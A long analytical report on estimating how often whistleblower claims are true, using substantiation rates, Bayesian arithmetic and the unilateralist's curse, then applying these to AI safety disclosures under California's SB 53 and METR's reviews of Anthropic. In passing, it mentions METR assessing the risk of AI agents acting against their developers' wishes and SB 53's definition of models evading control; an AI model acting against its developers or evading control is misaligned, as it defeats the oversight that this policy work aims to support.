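Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports and many more false ones. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share of reports, so they were less likely to confirm a true one. If both types of employee are equally likely to face misconduct, the chance that misconduct was both reported and investigated was about 65% without protection and 60% when any report brought protection. When employees were protected only after investigators had confirmed misconduct, the chance was about 68%, slightly higher than without protection, and false reports did not increase.

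The percentages do not carry over to real workplaces. Participants earned about €21 on average, faced no penalty for a false report and did not have to invent any details. The instructions described reporting as asking the prosecutor to start an investigation, so some participants may not have thought of it as lying. Between 14% and 23% of employees reported innocent employers even when reporting gave them no protection, which suggests that confusion or spite caused some of the false reports. The large differences between versions of the experiment are still good evidence that people make more false reports when the report itself benefits them.

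#### Do rewards and protection invite lies?

Critics argue that an employee who expects to be fired can file a complaint to gain legal protection, and that large rewards tempt people to invent wrongdoing. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of law and economics research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) conclude that in theory rewards encourage people to expose misconduct but may also have unwanted side effects. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a study of New York City's government that describes poor performers filing claims to keep their jobs. They also note that employees face no real penalty for unfounded claims in US Labor Department cases. They report that OSHA dismissed 56% of 27,921 cases between 2006 and 2016, but a dismissal is not evidence that the employee lied.

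Defenders reply that lying is risky and usually unprofitable. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime, and EU countries must penalize people who knowingly make false reports. A whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act faces years of litigation. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, state that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US reward programs. Their model supports rewards only if courts are accurate enough, and larger rewards call for tougher penalties for false reports. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, reviewed the evidence on the benefits and costs of rewards and concluded that much of the writing in the debate, even by important institutions, has no empirical support or contradicts independent research. Spagnolo co-wrote both papers,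 so they are not independent.

The evidence favors the defenders of rewards. The SEC and the Justice Department pay whistleblowers only when a case brings in money, much like the version of the experiment that protected only people whose reports of misconduct were confirmed. False reports were no more common in that version than with no protection at all. Rewards may still attract careless tips, because filing takes little effort and a lucky guess could pay well, but someone who submits a guess in the hope of a reward is not necessarily lying.

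Protection from retaliation is harder to judge. Most laws protect a reasonable belief even if it proves wrong, which resembles the version with the most false reports. But a real complaint does not automatically protect a worker's job. The worker has to persuade an investigator or a court, and only about a quarter of OSHA's cases end with a settlement or a finding for the worker. Deliberate lies probably make up a few percent of reports, far fewer than honest mistakes, but that is a guess based on staff impressions and incentives.

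### Plausible ranges for the two rates

If investigators are more likely to uphold a true claim than a false one, the overall substantiation rate must lie between the false-finding rate, *f*, and the detection rate, *s*. Agencies substantiated 66% of the OSC disclosures on which they reported a finding, so their detection rate for those disclosures was at least 66%. At a company with the median hotline substantiation rate, the detection rate was at least 44%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors, so its false-finding rate for them was at most about 22%. By the same reasoning, at most 24% of false retaliation claims at OSHA ended in a settlement or a finding for the worker.

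| Rate | Plausible range | Measured | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*s*) | 50–90% | Minimums of 44% at the median company and 66% for OSC disclosures | The upper end, and applying the range to other investigators |
| False-finding rate (*f*) | 2–20% | Maximum of 22% for NRC reactor concerns | The lower end, and applying the range to other investigators |

The measured limits rest only on the assumption that investigators do better than chance, but each applies to a single program and its mix of claims. The detection rate is probably below 90% because even experienced agencies overlook evidence, and some true claims leave little evidence to find. The false-finding rate is unlikely to be zero because an honest mistake can look convincing, but it should be fairly low because investigators normally need some evidence before they uphold a claim. If settlements count as successes,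 a false-finding rate of 5% to 25% is more realistic.

The detection rate also varies with the subject of the claim. It could be near 90% for a missing machine guard and below 50% for a manager's hidden motive, or for a fraud that investigators do not understand.

Both ranges apply only to claims that someone investigates. If screening lets through half of the true claims and investigators confirm 70% of those, the program confirms 35% of the true claims it receives.

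## Estimating how often a lone discloser is wrong

A substantiation rate can be converted into the share of claims that were true, using estimates of how often investigators confirm true claims and false ones, but the result is usually a wide range. Suppose a regulator substantiates 22% of claims, about the rate for safety concerns at US reactors, and wrongly confirms 2% of false ones. If its investigators miss 10% of true claims, about 23% of all claims were true. If they miss 70%, about 71% were.

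Even an exact figure would be an average over everyone who made a claim, including people who reported the same problem as their colleagues. If 100 people could have reported something and only one did, the silence of the other 99 is also evidence. How much it counts against the report depends on how free they were to speak.

### From a substantiation rate to the share of true claims

Let *R* be the substantiation rate and *p* the share of claims that are true. Investigators confirm true claims at the detection rate, *s*, and false claims at the false-finding rate, *f*. The substantiated claims are the true ones that investigators confirmed plus the false ones they confirmed by mistake:

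*R* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *R* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*), so

*p* = (*R* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *R* = 0.22, *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02, *p* is 0.20 / 0.48, or 0.42. To check this, suppose 42 of 100 claims are true. Investigators confirm 21 of the 42 true claims and about 1 of the 58 false ones, for a total of 22, which matches *R*. They reject the other 78, of which 21 (27%) are true.

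The table gives *p* for other values of *s* and *f*, with *R* still at 0.22.

| Detection rate (*s*) | *f* = 0.02 | *f* = 0.10 | *f* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 30% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 60% | 20% |

A detection rate of 0.3 is below the plausible range for investigated claims, but a program that also screens out many true claims could have an overall rate that low. The values in the right-hand column are low because investigators who wrongly confirm 20% of false claims would substantiate nearly 22% of all claims even if almost all were false.

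If *s* is 50% to 90% and *f* is 2% to 20%, which are plausible ranges, between 3% and 42% of the reactor concerns would be true. The range would be 34% to 88% for reports at a company with the median hotline rate of 44%, and 66% to 100% for disclosures with a reported finding at the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), where the rate was 66%. OSC's range is higher at least partly because of its screening.

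Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct disease counts for faulty tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when *s* equals *f*, because a test that flags healthy people as often as sick ones gives no information about how many are sick. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction also needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the particular use. No whistleblower program has such estimates.

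In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated the detection rate for corporate fraud by comparing former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, with other companies. The former clients suddenly came under intense scrutiny, so frauds already under way there were more likely to surface. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times (range 24% to 45%). They then divided the rate of exposed fraud by the detection rate, which is the formula above with *f* set to zero, and concluded that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

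That one-third is the chance that a fraud surfaces by any route, including when nobody reports it, so it is not a value for *s*. It is also probably too high, since even intense scrutiny may have missed some frauds. The 10% is still a realistic figure for how common serious wrongdoing is, although it is based on alleged frauds that companies settled out of court.

### When many claims go unexamined

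The formula assumes that someone examined every claim in the count. If investigators examined only some of them, the formula applies only to those, and the rest could all be true or all be false. Suppose they examined 20 of 100 claims and found that 10 were true. Between 10% and 90% of the 100 claims could then be true. The width of this range always equals the share of claims that nobody examined, which here is 80%.

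Manski and Molinari faced the same problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020). By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so test results alone left a range of possible infection rates more than 99 percentage points wide. They narrowed the range by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since most people needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. That assumption put the rate between 0.1% and 52%.

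A similar assumption is reasonable for programs that screen for credible claims. The table applies it to OSC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-finding rate for claims with a finding.

| Program | Claims received | Claims with a finding | True, of those with a finding | True, of all claims | The same, if unexamined claims are no more often true |
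|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSC, fiscal 2025 | 2,535 | 47 | 70% | 1–99% | 1–70% |
| FAA, fiscal 2022 | 154 | 37 | 44% | 11–86% | 11–44% |

(The OSC row treats the year's findings as if they concerned disclosures received that year.)

The assumption lowers the upper limits but leaves the lower ones unchanged. It could be wrong for programs such as the German reporting office, which closes some promising reports to protect the discloser's identity.

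Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, raises the lower limit on infection prevalence by assuming a maximum for how strongly testing favored infected people. A similar assumption would raise the lower limit for disclosures. If the odds of getting through OSC's screening to a finding were at most ten times as high for a true disclosure as for a false one, at least 20% of all disclosures would be true, instead of 1%. But the factor of ten is invented, and estimating the real one would require investigating a sample of the claims that OSC turned away.

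Some organizations could not calculate the share of reports they investigated. Ercole (2026) argues in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* that files in Britain's National Health Service may list a report as "unsubstantiated" without recording whether anyone investigated it. A new manager who inherits several such files has reason to trust the next report less, even if previous managers never investigated the earlier ones.

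### Two different error rates

The share of claims that are false, 1 − *p*, is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, *e*, which is the chance that one insider reports wrongdoing when there is none. The false-alarm rate is a share of people, most of whom never report anything, rather than a share of reports.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are breaking the law, and each company has 100 insiders. Each insider at a lawbreaking company has a 5% chance of reporting it (the speaking rate, *h*), and each insider at an honest company has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. The 10,000 insiders at lawbreaking companies will send about 500 true reports, and the 90,000 at honest companies will send about 90 false ones. About 15% of the reports will be false, even though only one in 1,000 insiders at honest companies raises a false alarm.

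Now suppose only 10 of the companies are breaking the law. Insiders will file about 50 true reports and 99 false ones, so 66% of reports will be false. They are exactly as careful as before, but there is less wrongdoing to report. A high share of false reports therefore doesn't prove that insiders are careless.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study actions that any member of a group can take alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. In their model everyone wants what is best for all, but each person's estimate of the action's value contains a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, there is about a 50% chance that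 at least one makes this mistake and acts. The highest estimate decides the outcome, which is also why auction winners tend to have overestimated the prize.

For whistleblowing, the relevant mistake is a false alarm. One insider at an honest company stays silent with probability 1 − *e*. If insiders decide independently, all *n* of them stay silent with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

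1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% with 10 insiders, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A large organization can therefore expect a false alarm eventually, even if nearly all of its staff are careful. But having more insiders also raises the chance that someone will report real wrongdoing, so this doesn't mean that any particular report is probably false.

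The curse also applies when a person is right about the facts but wrong to publish them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the US war in Vietnam. Most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. They disagreed with Ellsberg about whether to publish, so their silence was not evidence that the documents were false.

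The paper proposes that people in this position counter the curse by becoming less willing to act alone, for example by imagining how a vote of everyone able to act would turn out. It concedes that Ellsberg would have kept quiet under this rule, and that the curse may have done some good if other pressures already made people too reluctant to act. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such pressures, including conformity, loyalty to friends and punishment of dissenters, are still strong. All three are common in workplaces, so the advice to be more cautious applies less strongly to potential whistleblowers than to people who risk nothing by acting.

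Another LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that the curse depends on people following their own impressions without considering what others may know. A more careful person would reason that speaking up matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that the others' silence may mean they saw a problem with the claim. In the post's example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and those who think action is worthwhile should act only about 15% of the time. If insiders reason this way, they will raise fewer false alarms, but many who believe a claim will also stay silent.

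### One report from 100 insiders

Suppose an outsider hears that someone has reported one of the 1,000 imaginary companies. As before, 10% of the companies are breaking the law, the speaking rate is 5% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. The 10% matches the estimate by Dyck and colleagues, but the other two rates are invented.

If the outsider knows only that there has been at least one report, the calculation is:

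- At a lawbreaking company, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994, so about 99.4 of the 100 have one.
- At an honest company, the chance is 1 − 0.999^100 = 0.095, so about 85.7 of the 900 have one.
- The chance of wrongdoing is 99.4 / (99.4 + 85.7), or 54%.

If the outsider knows that exactly one insider reported and the other 99 did not, the result is very different:

- At a lawbreaking company, the chance of exactly one report is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 0.031, so about 3.1 of the 100 have one.
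- At an honest company, the chance is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999^99 = 0.091, so about 81.5 of the 900 have one.
- The chance of wrongdoing is 3.1 / (3.1 + 81.5), or 4%.

The chance is so low because lawbreaking companies would produce an average of five reports each, and very few would produce only one. About 85% of all reports in this example are true, but most of the true ones come from companies where several people spoke up. A program's overall share of true claims can therefore be a very poor guide to how often people who report alone are right.

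Suppose fear of retaliation cuts the speaking rate to 1%. The chance of exactly one report at a lawbreaking company becomes 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99 = 0.37, so about 37 of the 100 have one. The number of honest companies with exactly one report stays at 81.5, so the chance that a company with a lone report broke the law rises to 37 / (37 + 81.5), or 31%.

The report raises the odds of wrongdoing, and colleagues' silence lowers them. With a speaking rate of 5%, an insider is 50 times as likely to report a lawbreaking company as an honest one, so the report multiplies the odds by 50. Each silent colleague multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.999, so 99 of them together divide the odds by about 145. With a speaking rate of 1%, the report multiplies the odds by only 10, but the silence divides them by only about 2.4. Colleagues' silence is therefore weaker evidence against a claim when they were less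 free to speak.

Fear of speaking up makes a lone report more convincing only up to a point. With 100 insiders and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance that a lone report is true peaks at 31%, when the speaking rate is 1%. Below that rate, the chance falls because true reports become almost as rare as false alarms. At 0.1%, the speaking rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a report would be no evidence at all.

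These calculations assume that fear does not change the false-alarm rate. That is doubtful, because someone who is sincerely mistaken expects the same retaliation as someone who is right. If fear cut the rates of true reports and false alarms to a fifth, the probability of wrongdoing given exactly one report would be 68%.

### How free were the others to speak?

In ordinary conversation, people often treat silence as agreement. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg claims that listeners are entitled to do so by default, but *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticizes this claim for ignoring real-world conditions. When staff can lose their jobs for dissenting, their silence is weak evidence that they agree with management.

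*Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes a more useful test from the philosopher Charles Pigden. If an insider would lose little and gain a lot by exposing a secret, continued silence is a reason to doubt that the secret exists. By this test, silence is stronger evidence against a secret at a company whose staff can report anonymously and earn a share of a large penalty than at one whose staff would lose their careers for reporting.

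Insiders can be extremely unlikely to speak out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the yearly chance that one insider exposes a secret, using three secrets that did come out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ran from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000. They are deliberately low, because he counted whole workforces as insiders even though many employees knew nothing. But he left out secrets that never came to light, which would have lowered the estimates.

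At the FBI's rate, an insider would have about a 0.15% chance of speaking out within six years. If insiders at the imaginary companies spoke out at that rate, exactly one report would raise the probability of wrongdoing from 10% to only about 13%. False alarms may also be rarer in such secretive organizations, but Grimes did not estimate their rate.

Colleagues may also stay silent to protect themselves. Ercole argues that hospital staff who support a report have to give evidence, which invites questions about their own part in the problem. In his model, colleagues who privately believe a report keep quiet. Legal protection for the original discloser does not help these colleagues, so it can increase the number of reports without increasing the number confirmed. The model is theoretical and assumes what people gain or lose, so it offers a plausible reason for silence but does not measure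 how common such silence is.

Threats can produce the same silence. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a wrongdoer who can punish the only witness. If the authorities act on every report, the wrongdoer can treat any intervention as a sign that the witness talked. According to the published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, authorities that respond too readily can shut down reporting altogether. An absence of complaints could mean that nothing is wrong or that the threats are working.

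Silence is also uninformative when the other insiders could not see the problem. Suppose only 3 of the 100 insiders, including the discloser, had access to the relevant records. Then only two people's silence counts as evidence. The chance of wrongdoing after a single report is 83%, compared with 4% if all 100 had access and the speaking rate was 5%.

Others may also keep quiet because someone has already reported. If nobody repeats a report, a lawbreaking company never has more than one, so "exactly one report" means the same as "at least one report", and the chance of wrongdoing is 54%. Even if people do repeat reports, 54% is often the right figure for outsiders, because regulators and companies keep reports confidential, and a discloser who appears to be alone may just be the only one outsiders have heard about.

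### What a second report adds

If insiders decide independently, a second or third report makes a large difference. The table gives the chance of wrongdoing at one of the imaginary companies by the exact number of insiders who report.

| Reports from 100 insiders | Speaking rate of 5% | Speaking rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 31% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 99% | 98% |

Each additional report multiplies the odds by about 53 in the first column and 10 in the second. But insiders often rely on the same evidence. If three employees read the same misleading memo, they can all make the same mistake, so the second and third reports add little evidence.

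Suppose 1% of the 900 honest companies have a memo so misleading that insiders there report at the same 5% rate as insiders at lawbreaking companies. Outsiders can't distinguish these 9 companies from the 100 lawbreaking ones by counting reports. The chance of wrongdoing therefore can't exceed 100 / 109, or 92%, however many insiders report. With exactly three reports, it is 91% instead of 99%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit for police line-ups. In the experiments they drew on, witnesses failed to pick out the guilty person 48% of the time and would pick a given innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then assumed a 1% chance that the line-up was biased, in which case 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If the suspect was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses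 could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness lowered that probability, because such complete agreement was more likely if the line-up was biased.

Shared evidence also changes the unilateralist's curse. The formula 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n* holds only if insiders make mistakes independently. If all 100 made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.1% instead of 9.5%, but each false alarm would come from all 100. Real workplaces fall between these two cases.

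Research on juries addresses this problem. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of fairly accurate, independent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, so their votes are not independent in the way the theorem requires. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on what people have seen and how they influence one another. Two engineers who never discuss a test may still both rely on its faulty results. A second report is therefore worth most when it comes from someone with a separate source of information, such as an engineer who ran a different test.

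Witnesses may also report strategically. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model a boss who could commit two offenses, each in front of a different employee. A judge convicts if the boss has probably committed at least one offense, and the penalty is severe. Conviction requires both employees to accuse the boss, so the boss commits at most one offense. An employee who sees an offense expects the other to have seen nothing, and fears retaliation if they are the only accuser. An employee who saw nothing has more reason to accuse the boss, because the other may have seen an offense. The reports therefore reveal little about what happened, and with more employees, the reports together reveal even less.

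The model's precise result depends on its assumptions, including that the wrongdoer carefully calculates the risk of conviction. But the model shows a real difficulty with requiring corroboration, because a wrongdoer can make sure that no two people witness the same offense. Outsiders may then be unable to expect more than a lone report.

### Why no program's data identify the false-alarm rate

To calculate *e*, a program would have to divide the number of insiders who raised false alarms by the number who could have reported something when nothing was wrong. Programs have neither number, because they cannot tell which unresolved claims are false and do not count the people who had nothing to report and stayed silent.

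A program that knew whether every claim was true would still lack the second number. In the imaginary case, 90,000 insiders at honest companies sent 90 false reports, so *e* was 0.1%. If the same 90 reports had come from only 9,000 insiders, *e* would be 1%. The program would receive the same reports and publish the same substantiation rate in both cases.

Hotline figures give a rough upper limit on the rate of false reports. Even if every report were false, the median North American organization in NAVEX's benchmark would have received fewer than two false reports per 100 employees in 2025. Because these reports cover every subject from rudeness to fraud, the rate of false alarms about one particular serious danger must be much lower, though the benchmark doesn't measure how much lower.

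The University of Hamburg experiment measured both *e* and *h*. In it, a report from an unprotected employee raised the odds that misconduct had occurred by a factor of about three to five, far less than the factor of 50 in the imaginary case. Neither ratio is a reliable estimate for workplaces, because the first comes from a low-stakes game and the second from invented rates.

Researchers could get a better estimate by following all the insiders with access to a particular set of facts, whether or not they reported anything, and having independent experts establish what was true. They would also need to know who had spoken to whom and which documents each person had seen. Complaint files rarely contain that information, and they contain nothing about colleagues who never came forward.

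## How far the figures apply to AI safety claims

The formulas for estimating how often disclosers are wrong would also work for an AI company, but nobody has the numbers they require, so a starting estimate for an AI safety claim has to come from another field. Borrowed figures are most useful when an insider alleges that a company broke a specific rule, such as by skipping a test it had promised to run. They are less useful when the insider alleges that the tests were too weak, and no whistleblower program has a record of judging forecasts of catastrophe.

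Suppose a whistleblower claims that a test was skipped. In this hypothetical case, the estimated probability that the claim is true rises from a borrowed figure of 42% to 78% once the whistleblower produces a fairly convincing document. Other plausible assumptions give probabilities from 26% to 98%. Real cases can't narrow that range yet, because no official body appears to have published a finding on a safety disclosure by an employee of a leading AI company.

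### Four kinds of claim

The table sorts AI safety claims by what the insider alleges and matches each kind to the closest existing record.

| Allegation | Closest record | What would substantiate it | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke a law or its own published commitment | False Claims Act suits (about 30% end in a payment) | Records showing that the company did not do what the rule required | California's attorney general and courts, the EU's AI Office, or the SEC if the company misled investors |
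| The company punished someone for speaking up | OSHA complaints (24% end well for the worker) | Evidence that the disclosure contributed to the punishment | A court, or OSHA if one of its laws applies |
| Testing or safeguards are inadequate | Reactor concerns at the NRC (22%) and FAA cases with a finding (41%) | A repeated test, or an expert review against an agreed standard | The AI Office in the EU, but in the US mostly evaluators whom the company invites |
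| The technology is likely to cause a catastrophe | None | Only the catastrophe itself | Nobody |

California has turned some AI companies' promises into legal duties. *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; Wiener, 2025) requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promises an outside test before each release, investigators can check whether the test was done, much as they can check whether a hospital performed a scan it billed for.

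The 30% success rate for False Claims Act suits still applies only loosely to reports under SB 53. The law gives disclosers no share of the penalties, which removes one motive for weak claims, but reporting takes much less effort than suing, so more of the reports may be weak. A correct report can also fail on legal grounds, because the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

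Retaliation claims differ least across industries, because the question is always why the employer acted. OSHA's 24% is therefore a fair first guess for AI workers, though SB 53 cases would go to court rather than OSHA. An engineer could win a retaliation case without anyone examining the model.

Claims about inadequate testing are harder to settle. Suppose a tester objects that the company tried only 50 prompts before declaring a model unable to help with a cyberattack. An outside team could run 5,000 prompts, but someone would still have to decide how many are enough.

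A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

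An employee who had reported that the survey couldn't support the conclusion would have been right. If the employee had added that the model was therefore dangerous, METR's review would have contradicted that more alarming claim. The Office of Special Counsel would still count the disclosure as substantiated "in whole or part".

#### Forecasts of catastrophe

An engineer might warn of a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years while colleagues put the chance near zero. If five years pass safely, the odds that the engineer was right fall by only a tenth, because the engineer also thought five safe years were 90% likely. An investigator could not reasonably say the forecast had been refuted, and can check only the facts behind it, such as whether a model exceeded a score that the company had named as a danger sign.

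The law can protect an employee who reports such a forecast without anyone judging whether the forecast is correct. SB 53 covers an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

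### Reasons to expect similar rates

AI disclosers often have enough access to make claims that can be checked. The people who run a company's safety tests know which tests it skipped and what the others showed, just as a reactor technician knows which valves the crew inspected. SB 53's special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the reports it protects should come mostly from specialists. Companies also confirm more hotline reports from employees than from outsiders.

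AI development also leaves many records. Testers save prompts and scores, engineers discuss problems in writing, and managers approve releases. A company can redact the documents that SB 53 requires it to publish, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator who receives a report two years later should still be able to compare the two versions. These records are the best argument for applying the nuclear and aviation figures to claims about specific tests, because the easiest claims to settle in those industries also concern an action that someone should have recorded.

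AI workers probably also fear reprisal about as much as workers in other industries. An engineer who discloses may lose their job, reputation and valuable company shares. Strong demand for AI skills makes it easier to find other work, though perhaps not at a company that would be concerned by the disclosure. If so, colleagues' silence is no stronger evidence against a claim at an AI company than it would be in a factory or an airline.

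### Reasons to expect different rates

A nuclear inspector can check a plant against detailed rules and license conditions, but AI has few equivalents. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, November 2026) found that no California law set a substantive safety standard that an advanced model had to meet before release. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so the same conduct can be a violation at one company and legal at another. An employee can correctly report a breach at a company that promises ten tests and runs eight, but not at one that promises five and runs all five, even though the second company tests less.

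A substantiation rate for AI companies would therefore depend partly on how much they had promised. Vague promises would lower the rate, because investigators can't easily show that a company failed to test "appropriately".

Experts also disagree strongly, even about measurable things such as how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in September. In November METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, which surprised others but not Mowshowitz. These estimates don't all measure exactly the same thing, but if an investigator consulted only one of these experts, the finding could depend on which one. Forecasts of harm depend on many such judgments, so experts should disagree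 about them even more.

Self-selection could also change how strongly a report indicates wrongdoing. Many people join AI safety teams because they already believe the technology could be catastrophic. They may be more willing to speak up, but also quicker to see danger in an ambiguous result. In the earlier example of imaginary companies, a report multiplied the odds of wrongdoing by 50. If self-selection doubled the speaking rate to 10% but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, a report would multiply the odds by only 10.

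Colleagues who stay silent may be equally biased. Those who doubt the dangers or own shares in the company have reasons to interpret the same result as harmless.

The field is also small, and people move between its companies, regulators and research groups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California on implementing SB 53. By the time it was published, one co-author had joined the state agency that receives AI incident reports, another worked for Anthropic, and an adviser to the project had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but a discloser, a supportive colleague and the expert who reviews the claim may all have learned from the same few people. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence for the claim than agreement among people without those shared influences.

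These objections are stronger for some AI safety claims than for others. Disagreement about the future of AI has little bearing on whether a company ran a test on a particular date, but it could determine whether an investigator considers the test adequate.

### What an outsider could check at Anthropic

Investigators also need access, and METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows how much it matters. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a safety concern because very fast progress could leave too little time to test each model.

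METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index of test scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The published evidence alone is therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly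 a tripling of the rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. But METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR can't tell whether another expert would have interpreted it the same way.

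A British parliamentary committee could not get the missing evidence either. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined by letter to give it the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

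#### Two claims an employee could have made

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) uses METR's account to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher but might plausibly exceed 2.

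Suppose an employee had reported in August that the public version left out some of the company's uncertainty. Anyone with both documents could have confirmed this in minutes. Suppose the employee had instead reported that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outside experts worked for months without settling that question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The first disclosure would count as substantiated and the second as unresolved, although the same person could have made both from the same files.

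#### Access varies

Heavy redaction is not inevitable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. However, evidence about research speed is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about misbehaving agents.

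Companies can also refuse voluntary checks. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to advanced models, but the unit that evaluates them has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks at a cooperative company. If all 36 staff worked only on assessments of that size, they could finish about 60 a year, and fewer if companies resisted.

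Poor access to evidence lowers the detection rate, so a low substantiation rate would be especially hard to interpret. If limited evidence meant that an AI regulator detected only 15% of true claims, and it wrongly confirmed 2% of false ones, a substantiation rate of 10% would mean that about 62% of claims were true.

### Laws and reporting channels

The table gives the status of the main legal protections and channels in December 2026.

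| Law or channel | Status | Who it is for | Data on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yearly anonymized report from January 1, 2027 |
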